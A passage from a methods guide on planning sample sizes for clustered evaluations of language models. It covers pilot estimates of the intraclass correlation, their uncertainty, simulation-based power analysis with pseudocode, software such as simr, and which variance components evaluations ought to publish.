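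Qiu's first analysis of GSM-Symbolic let information leak from the pilot into the test data. It split the templates separately at each difficulty level, but templates at different levels can come from the same original question, so 28 to 37 questions appeared in both the pilot and the test data. Splitting by question left the ordinary score almost unchanged but lowered the ICC for pass@16 from 0.42 to 0.28. The new pilot had fewer questions, which may explain part of this drop. In a behavioural evaluation, paraphrases of the same scenario should likewise all go into either the pilot or the main study.

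A good prediction doesn't prove that problems share sources. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, has no source labels, so Qiu grouped its problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each draw took all the problems from 12 of these groups, the formula predicted a ratio of 3.14 and the measured ratio was 2.87. But the score varied mainly because the mix of subjects and difficulties changed between draws. When Qiu fixed the mix, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage. The evaluator should therefore fix the mix of topics first, then estimate the ICC among the scenarios that can still vary.

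All these results come from one preprint on maths and coding tasks. Qiu did not test multi-turn behaviour, where the simulated user adds another source of variation, so it is unknown whether the predictions would be as accurate there. A special pilot may also need too many model calls. The GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation, so such a pilot is worth running only if several evaluations use its results.

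### How imprecise is an ICC from a small pilot?

Medical researchers have studied this problem because they often randomise whole hospitals or schools. In *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?*, Eldridge, Costelloe and colleagues (2016) simulated pilots of the sizes common in medicine. Unless a pilot had many clusters and many participants, the sample size calculated from it was very imprecise and usually too small. According to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, the average pilot of this kind has only eight clusters.

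Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, give an interval for the ICC that is exact if the data follow a normal distribution. It starts from the ratio of the variation between clusters to the variation within them:

F = [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (1 − ρ)

Suppose a pilot with one model has ten conversations of eight prompts and happens to give the ICC of the invented evaluation, 0.21. Then F is 2.47/0.79 = 3.13. With 9 and 70 degrees of freedom, the F distribution has its middle 95% between 0.29 and 2.30, so the limits of the interval are

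lower limit = (3.13/2.30 − 1) / (3.13/2.30 + 7) = 0.04

upper limit = (3.13/0.29 − 1) / (3.13/0.29 + 7) = 0.55

A study would need 51 eight-prompt conversations per model at the lower limit, and 190 at the upper limit, to detect a 10-point difference between two listed models. A pilot of 50 conversations would narrow the interval to between 0.12 and 0.33, which corresponds to 73 to 130 conversations per model. These limits are approximate because yes/no scores aren't normally distributed. Shan notes that the usual large-sample intervals for clustered yes/no data also often perform poorly in small samples.

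If the true ICC is 0.21, about one in five pilots of ten conversations would give an estimate below 0.10. An evaluator who trusted that estimate would run at most 67 conversations per model and have at most 64% power instead of 80%.

The variance between models is even harder to estimate. The six rates in the invented evaluation have a standard deviation of 10.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 27 points. The number of models needed for a claim about models in general is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it is about 15 times larger at the top of the interval than at the bottom. Most evaluators cannot run a pilot with many models, so they need results from other studies.

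A small pilot can show which level matters most. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing reports that a small sample led to the same general recommendations about where to spend a budget as a full run eight times as large.

### Planning with an upper value

Planning for the ICC's upper limit is the safest choice, but it can require far more clusters. Lewis and Julious (2021), in *Sample sizes for cluster-randomised trials with continuous outcomes*, describe a trial that needs 50 clusters if the ICC is 0.05. A pilot with four clusters of 20 people puts the upper limit at 0.58, which would require 400 clusters. They suggest averaging the required sample size over all plausible ICCs, which gives 100 clusters. Because the required size rises in proportion to the design effect, this is equivalent to planning with the average plausible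 ICC.

The table applies these approaches to the ten-conversation pilot. The power figures are for a 10-point difference between two listed models.

| Planning value | ICC | Conversations per model | Power if the ICC is 0.21 | Power if the ICC is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot estimate | 0.21 | 97 | 80% | 52% |
| Average plausible value | 0.24 | 105 | 83% | 55% |
| Upper end of a one-sided 80% interval | 0.35 | 136 | 91% | 66% |
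| Upper end of the 95% interval | 0.55 | 190 | 98% | 80% |

Averaging gives little protection if the ICC is high. The one-sided 80% limit seems a reasonable compromise, especially if results from similar evaluations make the highest values unlikely. In *Is a pilot study useful*, Kerry, Eldridge and colleagues also recommend combining the pilot with outside information, because ICCs for similar outcomes tend to follow known patterns.

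When a condition varies within conversations, the cautious ICC to assume is the lower limit, not the upper one, because a low ICC raises the number of conversations needed.

For a given number of observations, a pilot usually estimates the ICC better with many small clusters than with a few large ones. In the example from Lewis and Julious, eight clusters of 20 give an upper limit of 0.28 for the ICC, while four clusters of 40 give 0.51.

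Unlike many medical researchers, evaluators can add to their sample at short notice. They can treat the first 50 conversations per model as an internal pilot, estimate the ICC from them, and then set the final number of conversations. They should decide in advance how the ICC will determine that number, and calculate the ICC within each model without looking at the difference between the models, because stopping when the difference looks significant would produce extra false positives.

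### Power by simulation

The closed-form sample sizes in the earlier section assume equal numbers at each level and simple patterns of correlation. Simulation can handle conversations of different lengths, carry-over between turns, or a simulated user who stops once the model gives way. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, made an early case for it in language research. The procedure is:

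1. Choose the effect to detect and a plausible value for each variance.
2. Generate an artificial dataset with the planned numbers of models, conversations and prompts.
3. Analyse it with the planned statistical model and test.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The power is the share of datasets in which the test finds a significant effect in the right direction.
5. Change the number of units at one level, keep the others fixed, and start again.

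The following pseudocode compares open and closed models in the nested layout, with M models of each kind, C conversations per model and T prompts per conversation:

```
detections = 0
repeat 1,000 times:
    for kind in (-0.5, +0.5):
        for each of M models:
            u = random normal(0, sd_model)
            for each of C conversations:
                v = random normal(0, sd_conversation)
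                for each of T prompts:
                    p = inverse_logit(base + effect * kind + u + v)
                    score = 1 with probability p, otherwise 0
    fit score ~ kind + (1 | model) + (1 | conversation)
    if p_value < 0.05 and estimate > 0:
        detections = detections + 1
power = detections / 1,000
```

For the invented evaluation, sd_model is about 0.5 and sd_conversation is about 1.2, both in log-odds. A base of −1.1 and an effect of 0.6 give average rates of roughly 25% and 35%. The evaluator should check these rates in the simulated data, because an effect in log-odds does not convert directly into percentage points.

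Changing one level at a time shows where extra units help. With ten models of each kind, 50 conversations per model and eight prompts per conversation, an approximate calculation gives 50% power to detect a 10-point difference. Doubling the models raises the power to 81%, doubling the conversations per model raises it to 52%, and doubling the prompts per conversation leaves it at about 50%. *A practical guide and power analysis for GLMMs* instead keeps the total number of observations fixed and changes the balance between individuals and repeated measurements, which suits a fixed budget.

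The number of simulated datasets limits how small a difference in power such comparisons can detect. According to *A power analysis framework*, 1,000 datasets give a margin of error of ±2.5 points when the true power is 80%. At 50% power the margin is about ±3 points, so simulation error could hide the small gain from doubling the conversations. With 10,000 datasets, the margin is ±1 point.

Evaluators should also run the simulation with the effect set to zero. About 5% of the datasets should then give a significant result in either direction. A higher share, which is likely with few models and the usual threshold of 1.96, means the calculated power is too high.

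The tutorial *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* stresses that a simulation is only as good as its inputs. The evaluator can allow for uncertain variances by drawing new values for each artificial dataset. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) similarly uses many plausible sets of variance components, instead of a single best estimate, to estimate the reliability of language models' ratings. For the ten-conversation pilot, drawing the ICC from its plausible range lowers the average power of 97 conversations per model from 80% to 77%. The range of individual power values, about 52% to 97%, is more informative than the average.

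Card and colleagues simulated experiments in which people rate generated text. Their simulation needed seven parameters, including how much raters differ, how much items differ, and how much each of these depends on the model. The most common design at a major 2019 conference had three raters per item and 100 items. With variances typical of their data, this design had adequate power only if two systems differed by about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

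### Software for planning

The R package simr automates these steps for regressions fitted with lme4. It generates new data from a fitted regression, refits the regression, tests the effect and counts the detections. Its `powerCurve` function repeats this for different sample sizes. The initial regression can come from a pilot, but the evaluator should replace doubtful variances and set the effect to the smallest one worth detecting.

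*Exploring the classical and numerical Delboeuf illusion*, a study of a visual illusion, used simr to plan a replication and took the effect size from its own results. This is risky because, as Card and colleagues explain, significant effects from small studies tend to be exaggerated. A plan based on an exaggerated effect calls for too few observations.

*evalci* is easier to use but less flexible. It reads data with one row per scored item, including output from two common evaluation programs. However, its power function has no settings for the numbers of models, conversations and prompts, and the documentation describes the correlation in its simulation mode as only indicative. It therefore suits single-prompt comparisons, or a first estimate that the evaluator then adjusts for clustering. A multilevel design needs simr or a short program like the one above.

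### What to publish for the next study

Planning would be easier if evaluations reported their variances. Card and colleagues had to estimate variances from a few large datasets because papers rarely gave them. Of the human-rating experiments they surveyed, 34% did not state the number of ratings per item. Messing surveyed ten language-model benchmarks and found none that separated out the variance due to prompt wording, temperature or interactions between factors.

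A small table could give a planner most of what they need by listing each level's number of units, variance component and share of the total variance. For the invented evaluation, the row for conversations would list 300 units (50 per model), a variance component of 0.042 and a share of 20%. The report should also give an interval for each component and say whether the conversations share scenarios and whether the components refer to the raw 0/1 scores or to log-odds. DCRI's *Intraclass Correlation Coefficient Cheat Sheet* warns that the ICC has several definitions for yes/no outcomes, and a planner has to use the one that matches the sample-size formula.

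Separate variance components are more useful than a single ICC because, as Żatuchin points out, only the components can show whether a study needs more repeats, more models or both. But his published components come from a regression that treats each combination of model and question as one group, so they cannot separate the variance between models from the variance between questions.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives a fuller example. It lists the variance components for people, models, prompt templates and other factors, and for many of their combinations. Differences between models made up 30.0% of the variance, and differences between the people being rated made up only 10.5%. Anyone planning a similar study can see that the choice of model needs more attention than the number of repeats.

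Small variance estimates are hard to interpret without a comparison, because chance alone can produce them. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) therefore argues that readers need to know what the same calculation gives on data without the effect in question. Evaluators can simulate such data with the program above by setting that effect's standard deviation to zero.

The number of units should also be clear at every level. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants in spoken conversations with a simulated caller, breaks down its 1,875 conversations per model. The main test runs 213 scenarios five times each, and tests under altered conditions add the other 810. Reviewers looked for duplicate scenarios within sections of the benchmark but not between them, so the number of distinct scenarios could be slightly lower than 213.

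The most useful data to publish are the raw scores, with one row per reply. Each row should identify the model and its version, the scenario, the conversation, the turn, the repeat and the judge. Other researchers can then calculate variance components for groupings that the original evaluators did not consider. If the prompts are too dangerous to release, code numbers can replace their text and preserve the structure of the data.

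The example analysis in the *evalci* paper compares nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Only the models' overall accuracies were public, so the analysis used made-up item-level results that matched them. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. The paper says that real item-level data could only reduce the number of non-significant gaps, because they would allow a paired test. That holds if the questions are independent, but clustering by subject could increase the number, and the overall accuracies are not enough to determine which effect is larger.
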